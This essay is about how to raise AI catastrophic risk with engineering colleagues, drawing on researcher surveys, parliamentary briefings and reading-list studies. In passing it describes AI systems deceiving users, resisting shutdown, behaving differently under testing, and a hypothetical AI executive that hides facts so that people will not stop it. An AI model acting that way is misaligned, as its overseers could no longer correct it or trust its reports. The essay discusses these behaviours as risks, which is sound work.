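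The claim about social feedback fits the experiments in which people changed their behaviour after learning what others believed. It is less useful to anyone who wants colleagues to reach considered views. An engineer who starts to worry because her colleagues worry has no better grounds than one who dismissed the subject because colleagues laughed at it. Still, social feedback may well affect whether she considers the arguments at all.

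The journalist Jasmine Sun gave more recent testimony in a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. In hour-long, off-the-record conversations, Sun had asked researchers at the leading AI companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all said they had no idea, and she found a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses were coming within a few years. Sun said that in Silicon Valley "doomer" has become a label for people who supposedly lack initiative and would have blocked the Industrial Revolution, and that it discourages young people from choosing careful work. She thought technical safety research suffered less from this, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm.

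Sun's account supports the 2022 testimony on status but differs on what people would admit. The researchers she spoke to talked freely about losing jobs to AI, at least in private, and she described the companies' leaders as very open about the risks. An engineer at such a company in 2026 has therefore probably heard of the dangers, so ignorance is a less likely reason for staying silent than it was in 2022. Sun did not report how many people she spoke to, and readers can't tell from her conversations whether the researchers hid their fears from one another or only from the public.

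### Biologists who thought they were the exception

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers and technologists about risks that could kill people and damage civilisation across the globe. About half worked in biotechnology and half in AI, so only about half the interviews offer a comparison from outside AI. Four fifths of the interviewees were in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

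Many of them had a reason for silence other than fear or disagreement. They liked finding out how things work and had little curiosity left for rules and policy. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and wished he didn't have to think about it. An epidemiologist recognised that governance mattered but left it to people with a passion for it. A computer scientist said that AGI developers knew somebody would have to build laws and institutions to control their work, but saw this as "somebody else's job". Colleagues like these may accept that a risk is real and know roughly what it is, so an article about it would tell them little new.

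The interviewees often presented themselves as exceptions. They described other scientists as uninterested in governance or hostile to it, then discussed in detail how to screen orders for synthetic DNA or when journals should withhold dangerous information. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, which would be pluralistic ignorance. Alternatively, people with opinions may have been more willing to take part in the study, in which case they could be right about their silent colleagues. Nathan and Hyams don't choose between these explanations, and their 15 interviews couldn't settle the question because they didn't include the silent colleagues.

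Some scientists in biotechnology disagreed openly. One interviewee, who had helped set up a consortium of gene-synthesis companies that screens orders, recalled having to "stare down" people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. Because they stated their position, he could at least answer it.

Interviewees also tended to be more critical of neighbouring fields than of their own. A researcher who had watched rules develop for DNA synthesis was "amazed" that there were none for designing new proteins. So if an engineer has little to say when asked about her own work, a colleague could ask what worries her about neighbouring work. The training-cost engineer, for example, might have firm opinions about how the company tests its models.

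### Whether sceptics are only uninformed

People who worry about a risk find it easy to believe that sceptics haven't read enough. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises, and his survey offers a way to test this. He mainly approached people who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some professional contacts. About ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers. Field took the survey's nine statements from objections raised in 42 of Vael Gates's interviews with AI researchers.

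He found two clusters of opinion. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving system. He calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. In the opposing view, AI is an uncontrollable agent. People who expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control also tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters are patterns among answers, and not everyone fits into one of them.

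Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about safety research. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of it. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 29 percent believed that future systems will be tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others. The gap was wider for scalable oversight. Only 15 percent of those who knew that concept said that people can always turn an AI system off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

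Familiarity and belief are only weakly linked across the whole sample, although these gaps look large. The strongest correlation between familiarity with a safety concept and any of the five main beliefs was −0.30, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. That correlation was between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement with the off-switch statement, and it implies that differences in familiarity account for about 9 percent of the differences in belief. Knowing about the alignment problem itself made hardly any difference. Familiarity with any of the three concepts in Field's analysis was almost unrelated to whether respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.09.

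Even the weak link may have little to do with learning. The ten or so safety researchers knew the concepts and firmly rejected the idea of a dependable off switch. The survey was so small that they alone could have produced much of the correlation, and they may have been worried before they learned the concepts. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in ordinary machine learning, were somewhat more likely to say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, with a correlation of 0.28. Inferring from this that worried people simply need to study more mathematics would be no worse than the usual inference that sceptics simply need to learn more about safety.

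Field also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three warned of danger from AI or other technology, and the fourth, a magazine article about preventing the malicious use of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor human extinction. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the readings had an effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics merely lack information, because only 87 people got past the reading and each spent a few minutes on one text, which is too little time to become familiar with a field.

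Some respondents gave reasons that a safety researcher would have to answer. One argued that current language models have no motives or objectives of their own. Another objected to a reading that extrapolated a trend line, since the same logic applied to computer chips would eventually predict impossibly small transistors. Either objection may be wrong, and the first would need to be rechecked as language models change, but both respondents identified the step they rejected. A third complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which shows that they disliked the reading but gives little indication of what they thought was wrong with its argument.

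People who know about AI in general seem to be less gloomy about it than people who know about AI safety. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 2025 survey answers from 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with answers from 212 members of the public. They found that 83 percent of the public thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46 percent of the practitioners. Asked about the future, 77 percent of the public and 51 percent of the practitioners expected a negative effect. The survey can't show whether practitioners are less negative because they understand the technology better, because they earn their living from it, or because optimists go into the field. Among the public, though, people with technology jobs outside AI did not differ significantly from everyone else, so general technical knowledge probably isn't the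 whole explanation.

The sample came from mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European, so the percentages are rough. The question also covered every kind of effect, from false information to medicine, so a negative answer doesn't necessarily mean that someone expects a catastrophe. Still, about half of these practitioners took a negative view of the technology they were working on. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of them may stay in order to steer it in a better direction. Others may need the salary or like the technical problems. A manager shouldn't assume that an engineer approves of where the work is heading just because she stays in the job.

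## Raising the subject with a colleague

People who have had many conversations about AI risk give much the same advice for raising it with a colleague like the training-cost engineer: wait for an occasion, ask before explaining, tie the question to her own work, admit uncertainty, offer one next step, and stop when she loses interest. Some of this advice draws on interviews with researchers. The rest comes from the experience of people who want such conversations to succeed and may overrate how well their own went.

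### From the first question to a next step

A news event, a design review or a surprising test result gives a specialist a reason to raise the subject other than his own worry. Suppose a training run costs a fifth less than the last one, and his colleague has to explain the result to the team anyway. Asking her then who else could now afford such a run adds a minute to the discussion, while asking at another time would interrupt her work.

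The evidence for waiting until the subject is in the news is indirect. A technology founder writes in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) that anger about child safety surged in a British survey in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok was at its height. García Martínez (2026), in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that such images led some UK parliamentarians to seek a deeper understanding of AI. News evidently draws attention to a subject, but neither account shows that it makes a conversation go better. The conversation can go worse if the news is about an accident at their own company, because a colleague who worked on the system may hear the question as blame. If no occasion comes up for a month or two, a specialist can invite the colleague for coffee and say what the conversation will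 be about.

He should then find out what she thinks before he explains anything. Vael Gates, who interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers in early 2022, began by asking what excited and worried them most about AI. Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022) argues that people with established careers already have a worked-out picture of the world, so fitting a new idea into it takes more dialogue than it does with younger people. If the engineer believes that testing would catch any dangerous model, her colleague can focus on testing. *Talking to friends and the public*, a guide from ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit AI far more capable than people, also recommends listening first. This advice comes from practitioners, and Gates's interviews can't show that a lecture would have done worse, because Gates put questions to everyone.

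There is better evidence for tying the question to her own work. Gates got answers from 55 of the researchers about whether they would work on AI alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more, or would need incentives or a more specific research question. Others said that they had different skills and priorities, or that they would first want to see examples of the problem in existing systems. Gates (2023), in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, concluded that researchers wanted concrete problems close to their current work, not general philosophical ideas. This finding applies only roughly here, because changing a research topic is a much bigger request than thinking about a question over lunch. The conversation could also stay too close to her component, so that they discuss idle chips for an hour and never get to what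 the runs are for.

When the training-cost engineer's colleague does explain his own worry, he should say how sure he is of each part of it. An example from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, shows why. In 2019 he represented Google at a dinner that OpenAI held about its language model GPT-2, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) still thinks he was right that GPT-2 was harmless, but now believes that the people who worried about its successors had the better argument. The colleague could likewise say that he doubts the current model is dangerous, thinks a later one might be, and has no idea how much later.

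The evidence that such admissions help is mostly anecdotal. One blogger got hostile reactions to a post warning that ultrasonic humidifiers put harmful particles in the air. He rewrote it to concede that the humidifiers don't always make particles and that the particles may be harmless. The hostility stopped, although most of the content was the same.

The conversation also needs to give the colleague something to do. Halfway through one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what a single politician could do, saying that a person could go home "very aware" but no wiser about how to act. Since then she has brought up practical steps earlier. An engineer's step can be much smaller, such as spending half an hour with someone who tests the models, or adding a line to a design document about who else could use the method. Interest alone may not lead to action. Of Gates's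 13 potentially interested researchers, 11 answered a follow-up email about five months later, and none reported a new action at work. The group is too small to prove anything, but suggesting one specific action takes little effort.

Someone who raises the subject with an engineer should let it drop if she starts giving one-word answers or turns back to her screen. He will be working with her next year, so he has more to lose than a canvasser. García Martínez once worried about the time while an MP queued to buy her colleague a coffee. The colleague told her afterwards that people who rush through their talking points seem to want to sell something and run away. Gates, too, held back questions that seemed likely to frustrate an interviewee. That made the data patchier, but nearly everyone replied to the follow-up.

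### Gates's interviews

Gates's interviews are useful because they record what many researchers said to the same person and whether they thought, months later, that the conversation had made a difference. Gates held them in February and March 2022, and each took 40 to 60 minutes. Five interviewees came from recommendations. The project's website, *Interviews*, describes the other 92 as randomly selected from people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

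Even if the invitations were random, the people who accepted them were not a random sample. The email offered payment for an interview about how researchers saw AI and its future, and didn't mention AI safety. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5 percent of the conference researchers responded, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable people who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money. If that figure is right, filling the 92 places took more than 1,800 invitations. Two thirds of the 97 interviewees worked only in universities, and 28 had a post in industry, including seven who also had an academic post. The most common rank was doctoral student.

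After the opening questions, Gates described AI systems general enough to do every current human job, including a chief executive's, and asked whether and when they would exist. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. To illustrate, Gates imagined an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, and explained how hard it is to turn such instructions into mathematics. A second argument, based on instrumental convergence, was that a system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. If people had to approve the AI executive's plans from a one-page memo, it could do better by leaving out facts that might make them stop it.

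Seventy-three of the 97 people said at some point that such general systems would come. Thirty said at some point that these systems would never come, but nine of those also gave a date for their arrival. Gates's team checked four of these nine cases, and in all four the date came later in the conversation, so some people apparently changed their minds within the hour. At some point, 55 of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions accepted it, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the argument about switching off accepted that one. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever agreed. At least 18 people both accepted and rejected the argument about designers' intentions.

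Some who rejected the first argument thought that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, that testing would reveal faults before release, or that designers would choose better objectives. Others replied that people have conflicting aims too, which limits how much worse a machine's could be, or that a system needn't match its designers' intentions perfectly. Those who rejected the second argument usually said that nobody would design a system with such an incentive, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen interviewees considered deliberate misuse a bigger problem, and 11 thought that other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

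Many of these objections are predictions about what somebody else will do, so a colleague doesn't need to argue about them in the abstract. If the training-cost engineer says that testing would catch a dangerous model, the two of them can find out what their company tests for, how much time the testers get, and whether a bad result has ever delayed a release. The answers could just as easily reassure the colleague as worry the engineer.

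### What the follow-up can show

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees three yes-or-no questions. One asked for permission to publish the transcript, which the other 11 interviewees had already given. The other two asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Eighty-two people replied. The commonly quoted figures, 51 percent for a lasting effect and 15 percent for new actions, are percentages of those 82.

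| Answered yes | People | Of the 82 who replied | Of the 86 Gates emailed | Of all 97 interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting effect on beliefs | 42 | 51% | 49% | 43% |
| New action at work | 12 | 15% | 14% | 12% |

The top row shows that about half the researchers reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, but not how many Gates persuaded, because the question didn't ask in which direction their beliefs had moved. Someone who came away with a clearer idea of why the argument about designers' intentions fails could truthfully answer yes. About 21 of the 47 respondents who had accepted that argument reported a lasting effect, as did about 21 of the remaining 35, which is a higher share. As might be expected, new actions were more common among those who had accepted the argument. About nine of the 47 reported one, compared with three of the 35. The answers don't show whether an action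 was reading a paper or changing a research programme.

The larger difficulty is that Gates had no comparison group. Suppose an interviewee read about an impressive new model in May and began to worry. In July she might credit the interview, the model or both, but she cannot know what she would have thought without the interview. She may also want to give the organiser good news because the conversation was pleasant and paid. To separate these influences, Gates could have randomly chosen half of the researchers who agreed to talk, interviewed them immediately, and asked everyone the same questions about their beliefs and work in July before interviewing the rest. If 15 percent of the first half and 12 percent of the second had taken some new step on AI risk, the estimated effect of the interviews would be about 3 percentage points.

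Without that comparison, the figures show that many researchers found the conversation memorable and that few resented it. They also suggest that such a conversation usually won't lead to action, since 70 of the 82 reported no new action even though they were volunteers who enjoyed talking about their work. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* gives a similar impression. It reports that academics were increasingly open to the subject, but offers a guess that fewer than one in ten meaningfully changed what they did.

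Gates also found that neither an interviewee's forecasts about AI nor their sympathy for the arguments predicted whether the interview would affect them. A better predictor was their answer when asked at the end whether they had changed their mind about anything. Of the 58 people with an answer on record, 24 said yes, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect in July (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Nobody who said no later reported a new action. The rate of 24 out of 58 is probably higher than it would be elsewhere, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. A colleague who raises the subject can ask the same question, and it would be fair for them to answer it too.

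### Conversations since 2022

Most of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, and some didn't know how far AI had already come. A colleague who copied Gates's script today would tell engineers at AI companies much that they already know. He can also give examples from existing systems, which researchers wanted in 2022 but which were harder to provide then. García Martínez now tells parliamentarians about AI systems that deceive their users or resist being shut down, although no engineer programmed them to.

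According to the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, some researchers think their technology might kill everyone and are building it anyway, though Sun doesn't think this belief is common in the companies. A colleague would waste his time explaining the risk to a researcher who already believes this. He could instead ask what evidence would make her want the work to slow down, or what she thinks her own team should do differently.

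The newer studies closest to Gates's each have a limitation. Field's experiment had a comparison, but it tested short readings rather than conversations. García Martínez held 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. Her outcome is firmer than Gates's because supporters had to sign a public statement, and more than 100 parliamentarians did. Dividing 100 by 140 wouldn't give the briefings' success rate, however, because supporters also recruited one another and constituents wrote to their MPs. The briefings also had a different purpose. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes them as one-to-one meetings in which politicians were asked to publicly support binding regulation. Those who signed joined a campaign, but they may not have a considered view.

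### Starting small or starting with extinction

People who agree on all the steps above still disagree about which risk to mention first. Some start with failures of current systems and work up to larger dangers, while others name the worst outcome immediately.

The case for starting with everyday problems rests partly on the experience of an AI researcher who mostly talks to engineers working on practical systems. The researcher begins with problems they already face, such as specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its stated objective in a way that nobody wanted. The researcher mentions only at the end that the same problems could be catastrophic in a much more powerful system. The engineers hardly ever object, and often draw that conclusion themselves. The researcher met almost no real resistance except when leading with long-term risks or when listeners recognised the philosophical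 arguments and dismissed them as the product of too much science fiction.

Carlini thinks people should hear first about risks they find plausible. He argues that a system that could kill everyone would have to be very capable and able to act without human oversight. Less capable systems could already run convincing frauds on a huge scale, put millions out of work or help a government watch all its citizens, so those harms are more likely and would come first. He says many reasonable researchers dismiss these nearer dangers too, because they associate any warning with stories of extinction. He acknowledges that he could be wrong if AI went from generally capable to superhuman in days or weeks, leaving no time to learn from the smaller harms, or if those harms arrived gradually and people got used to them.

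The best argument against starting with smaller problems is that it can leave out the main point. One reader of the AI researcher's account replied that faults in present systems are to be expected in a young field, and asked why engineers wouldn't fix them along the way, as they do in other fields. To answer, a speaker has to explain why a capable system might hide its faults or resist correction, which brings him to the extreme case anyway. Another reader said that most people readily agreed with the gentle version, but that none changed what they did unless they were already involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A speaker who expects catastrophe but talks only about fraud also misleads his listener about what he believes.

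Experience in Parliament shows that speaking bluntly about extinction need not drive people away. The campaign statement's first sentence mentions the risk of extinction from AI. When García Martínez and her colleagues first showed it to staffers and MPs, they were repeatedly told that nobody would sign anything containing that word, and she almost believed it. The statement has since gained more than 100 signatures, and she advises campaigners not to drop a central message just because a few early listeners dislike it. But the sentence also says that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern, which may have offset the effect of the word "extinction". An engineer is more likely than a politician to ask how AI would cause it.

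ControlAI has the best case for naming extinction first, but it does not recommend that blunt opening everywhere. In its guide for conversations with friends, it advises supporters to start with what the other person already cares about, then move from current capabilities to near-term concerns and finally to longer-term risks. This is close to Carlini's order.

The experimental evidence is about the public. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults and published in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers measured how willing each made them to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job loss 58 and human extinction 14. The result is strong evidence for someone planning a petition but less useful for helping an engineer think, because the harm that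 gets the most people to sign something may not be the one most worth her attention. The same essay cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This weakens the common complaint that opening bluntly with extinction distracts people from present problems.

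The training-cost engineer's colleague can sensibly begin with something she can check, such as the falling price of a training run. But he should get to the larger claim in the same conversation if he believes it, and if she asks whether he thinks AI could kill everyone, he should answer directly. Starting small would only waste the time of someone who already knows the arguments about extinction.

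### One conversation, two ways

The following invented scenes show how the advice might work in practice. In the first, an engineer is two days away from the start of the next large run. A colleague who has been reading about AI risk all weekend stops at the engineer's desk and asks, "Doesn't it bother you that you're helping to build something that could wipe us out?"

She keeps typing. "I move data between chips."

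"Somebody has to move it, or the thing doesn't get built. A lot of experts say there's a 10 percent chance it kills everyone."

"Ten percent of what? How did they work that out?"

He doesn't know. "These are people who understand it far better than we do," he says. She tells him she has a bug to fix. That evening he sends her five links, one of them to a three-hour video. She means to look at them after the launch, but by then they are far down her inbox.

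In the second version he waits until the run has finished. She has just shown the team a chart on which the cost falls from ten million dollars to eight. As they walk back from the meeting, he asks, "Who else could afford a run like that now?"

"Nobody new. You'd still need thousands of chips."

"What if the price halves twice more?"

She works it out. "It's two million, so I suppose it's a few dozen companies. But they'd need our code or have to come up with the same trick. I'd give them a year."

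"That's the bit I keep thinking about," he says. "We test our models for dangerous abilities before anyone uses them. I'm not sure a company with two million dollars would bother. Maybe it doesn't matter, because anything you can train for that is too weak to hurt anyone. I don't know."

"It'd be years behind ours, though," she says. "If a model like that can do real damage, ours could have done it already, and we'd have noticed."

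He says he hasn't thought of that. "We'd only have noticed if somebody tried it with ours. But you might be right. I'm having coffee with one of the testers on Thursday to ask which of last year's models worried them. Do you want to come?"

"I'll come," she says. "I still think you're wrong."

The first conversation fails before he says anything false. He has picked the busiest week of the quarter, and his opening question contains an accusation, so she defends her job instead of thinking about the risk. When she asks where the 10 percent comes from, as a curious engineer would, he appeals to authority. In the second conversation he asks something that she can answer better than he can. He tells her what worries him and where his reasoning might be wrong, which makes it easy for her to object, and her objection improves the discussion. The word "extinction" doesn't explain the difference.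 Even the first conversation might have recovered if he had known how people arrive at the 10 percent figure and what its weaknesses are.

### Whether this is manipulation

An engineer might feel manipulated if she found out that her colleague had waited for the right moment and planned his first question, and some of the advice deserves that suspicion. The AI researcher who starts small likes to mention weak arguments against worrying so that listeners refute them themselves, and says that what remains is then a "pretty easy sell". ControlAI's guide recommends answering sceptics with a "bridging technique", which means acknowledging their point and then returning to the core message. Politicians do much the same in television interviews to avoid questions. The technique may keep a conversation calm, but it doesn't help the sceptic find out whether her point was good.

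Gates thinks the relationship between two people affects how open they are to discussion, apart from how persuasive the arguments are, and compares this to therapy. Being friendly isn't dishonest, and hardly anyone considers an unwelcome idea while feeling attacked. But an engineer who agrees only because she likes her colleague hasn't reached a considered view.

Choosing a good moment and a clear example is ordinary consideration, and any teacher does both. It becomes manipulation when the method would stop working if the listener knew about it. The colleague in the second scene could tell her that he had waited for the cost figures before raising this, without weakening his case. Someone who had deliberately chosen weak counterarguments could not admit it so easily. García Martínez warns against changing the message to suit each listener, because people talk to each other. A colleague can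 also give the best opposing argument he knows, and mean it when he says that he might change his mind.

A manager has to be more careful than a peer. An engineer who reports to him may not feel free to end the conversation, and may agree with him because he writes her performance review. He can tell her that her view won't affect the review, but it is safer for someone outside her reporting line to raise the subject.

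### Whether the warning attracts builders

The other objection is that talking about a technology's dangers advertises its power. A writer who encourages people to spread warnings about AI describes someone trying to convince a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful, and that building it in a hurry could be disastrous. The first idea is easier to grasp, so the friend accepts only that, decides that the right people had better build it before the wrong ones do, and goes to help them. The writer has seen something like this several times but gives no details, so readers can't check the cases or judge how common they are.

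Gates found that believing in the eventual arrival of very general AI was close to a precondition for worrying about it, so anyone who explains the risk has to explain the power as well. A colleague who tells an engineer that AI could transform the economy should also explain how it could harm the people who build it, whoever they are, since that is what makes a race look unwise. A vague statement that AI is "dangerous" may do more harm than a detailed one, because it suggests that the technology is powerful without explaining what could go wrong.

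The objection matters less for the training-cost engineer than for many others. She already works at an AI company and knows how capable its models are, so one more conversation will hardly draw her in. An engineer at a payment network who has never thought about AI might well decide it sounds more exciting than payments. Even if that engineer then moved to an AI company, the move would be hard to interpret. Carlini wrote his essay about the dangers of AI in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic, another company that builds large models. A critic could say his worries didn't keep him from joining a developer, and a supporter could say an expert on attacking AI systems is most useful at one, but who is right depends on what he does there.

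## Choosing what to read and which events to attend

After a good conversation, the engineer often asks what she could read. One text chosen for her is easier to start than five links. Later she may want to hear a speaker, join a reading group or go to a workshop. These take more time, so it is worth first finding out what is known about their effects.

### Matching a text to a reader

The reader's field matters most, because it determines which claims she can check. If she can't check any, she has to trust the whole text or dismiss it. The training-cost engineer can judge a forecast of what a training run will cost in three years. A biologist who designs proteins would get more from an account of how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA.

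A first text should be short enough to finish in one sitting. Half an hour is a reasonable guess at the limit for someone who hasn't asked for more. The sender should time their own reading and then add time for unfamiliar terms, because people who know a subject misjudge how long newcomers need. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) admits that BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, often underestimated how long the technical readings in its part-time course would take.

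Technical depth is harder to get right. The best-rated readings on BlueDot's course were about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. That week also drew the most complaints, because several participants found the material very hard. An average rating doesn't show this split, so it is better to ask a colleague which paper she last enjoyed than to send her what most people liked.

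Engineers also look at who wrote a text, and those with little time can reasonably use an author's record to decide what to read. That record is a poor reason to accept the argument, since Hinton and LeCun both have strong records and disagree widely. The sender should therefore include the best opposing text he knows, written by someone who holds that view. If the first text argues that advanced systems will resist being switched off, the second should come from a researcher who expects them to remain tools, not from a worried author summarizing that position.

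### What machine-learning researchers liked in 2022

One small study has examined which introductions to AI safety appeal to technical readers. Gates and colleagues (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, randomly selected authors from three large machine-learning conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched the same eight pieces, which took three and a half hours by the organisers' estimate. Participants rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

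"More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first overall. A recorded talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, who works on language models, came next, followed by John Schulman's replies to common arguments and a short essay by Stuart Russell. Paul Christiano's overview of alignment research was sixth. The two least popular pieces were Ajeya Cotra's explanation of why alignment could be hard and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. People already worried about AI had tended to recommend the bottom three.

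The researchers preferred technical pieces written for, and usually by, people like them. In their comments, they asked to hear from AI researchers and to see evidence from experiments. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or extinction. But Gates came second although he is not an AI researcher, and Christiano came sixth although he had published machine-learning research.

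Small differences in the ranking mean little. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and one reader of the study calculated that a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Everyone also read the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them. Another reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, since people may call an argument deep when someone they respect makes it and speculative when a stranger does. Without such a test, we can't separate the researchers' liking for technical writing from their trust in its authors. Gates's talk may also have benefited because its viewers knew Gates was running the survey and were still waiting to be paid, though Gates recalled that they criticised it freely.

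More importantly, the study didn't measure whether anyone had changed their mind or learned the main arguments. In the online discussion of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, several people pointed out that the highest-rated posts say little about AI risk. One guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched Gates would at least learn that alignment is a field of research and why some people fear catastrophe. This is only a guess, but it identifies a real problem with choosing texts by their ratings. Someone who sends a colleague a text to help her reach a considered view could ask her a week later to explain the argument and the best objection to it.

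The eight pieces would make a one-sided reading list, because everyone who wrote them takes the risk seriously. A critic of the study complained that it seemed to assume their arguments were correct and only the framing needed work. This mattered little in a study of introductions, but an engineer who got the same eight pieces from a colleague and later found a good objection herself might wonder why he had left it out. Lists can also lean the other way, as when a company's internal safety page links only to articles about how well its safeguards work. One remedy is to ask a sceptical colleague to choose half the texts.

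### Texts that have aged

All eight pieces predate ChatGPT. The talk that came second, Gates (2022), presented GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E 2 and a system called Gato as signs of where AI was heading. It also cited a 2016 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years. An engineer who uses far stronger systems every day may dismiss the argument along with the examples.

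Other parts are still useful, such as an example from Gates that quickly explains specification gaming. A program learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points. It found a corner where it could circle for ever, picking up bonuses, and never finished the race.

| Piece in the 2022 study | What has aged | Kind of 2025 or 2026 material to use instead or beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's posts | The examples; readers can now compare the argument with what larger models turned out to do | A developer's safety report that compares a new model with the one before |
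| Gates's talk | The examples and forecasts | A recorded technical talk about experiments on current models |
| Bowman's essay | Its picture of the field, from before chat systems were common | A test report by an evaluator outside the company |
| Schulman's replies | Some of the objections people raise | A published exchange between a worried researcher and a sceptic |
| Christiano's overview | Most of the research it describes as current in 2019 | A recent survey of the field, or the programme of a research workshop |
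| Cotra's explanation | Its status as pure prediction | An experiment that looks for the behaviour she predicted |
| Russell's and Carlsmith's arguments | Little, because they depend less on particular systems | A recent reply by someone who rejects a premise |

An account of a real incident in which AI systems did something nobody had authorised is also useful, especially if an outside investigator wrote it. Technical talks are plentiful too. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that speakers presented evidence that leading models already deceive people and behave differently when they are being tested. Such material answers two of the complaints from 2022, that the arguments were speculative and lacked evidence. It is also biased, because a developer writing about its own model has a product to sell, and an alignment workshop invites people who think alignment is a problem.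 The sceptical text is therefore as necessary as it was in 2022, and it should also address the recent experiments.

### Seminars for biologists who had not asked for them

Written material reaches only people who choose to read it. Brian Rappert of the University of Exeter and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford wanted to reach scientists who had never thought of their work as relevant to weapons, so they spoke in seminar series that university departments already held and expected staff to attend. *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* (Rappert, Chevrier and Dando, 2006), a paper on implementing the treaty that bans biological weapons, describes 51 of these seminars, which drew about 1,500 participants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland, South Africa and the United States.

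A seminar took about 50 minutes. The presenters showed a slide about a real case, such as an Australian experiment in which an altered mousepox virus overcame the natural resistance of some mice. They then asked the audience a question, such as whether there are experiments that nobody should do or results that should stay unpublished. Whatever people answered, the presenters asked why. They mostly didn't share their own opinions, because they had found in early sessions that doing so stopped more discussion than it started.

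The presenters also revised the seminar as they went. Many British scientists said it was pointless to ask whether someone should do an experiment, because someone else would do it anyway. The presenters dropped some slides and added one that compared the limited research funding for many tropical diseases with the money newly available for likely weapon agents. If funding decides which research happens first, less research is inevitable than the scientists had assumed.

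Few participants had considered the subject before. In most groups, under 10 percent had heard of the mousepox experiment, although it was a standard example among security specialists. Across 24 British seminars, averaging 25 people each, only 19 people mentioned a relevant fact that the presenters hadn't supplied, and three of them got it wrong. Many people never spoke, so that count somewhat exaggerates the ignorance. American audiences knew more, partly because nearly all the institutions visited received biodefence funding, but they gave broadly the same answers as everyone else.

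Learning about the problem didn't make most participants want new rules. Those who spoke largely favoured doing the contentious experiments and publishing the results, and doubted that reviewing each project beforehand would work. But at one late seminar, the audience was mainly first-year students, who readily supported limits on research and publication. The presenters found that questions they had refined for sceptical professors did not suit these students. A talk that works well on a research team may need rewriting for new graduates.

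Persuading institutions to host the seminars was often the hardest part of running them. In the Netherlands the national academy of sciences endorsed the seminars and research funds covered the travel, but the organisers arranged only four of the eight they had planned. In South Africa a local researcher with good contacts arranged seven, and only one of the research universities she approached refused. Even there, participants in five of the seven questioned the organisers' motives, and some saw the subject as an American preoccupation. An outside speaker at a technology company can expect the same suspicion, and a host whom the engineers already trust will help more than an endorsement from a distinguished institution.

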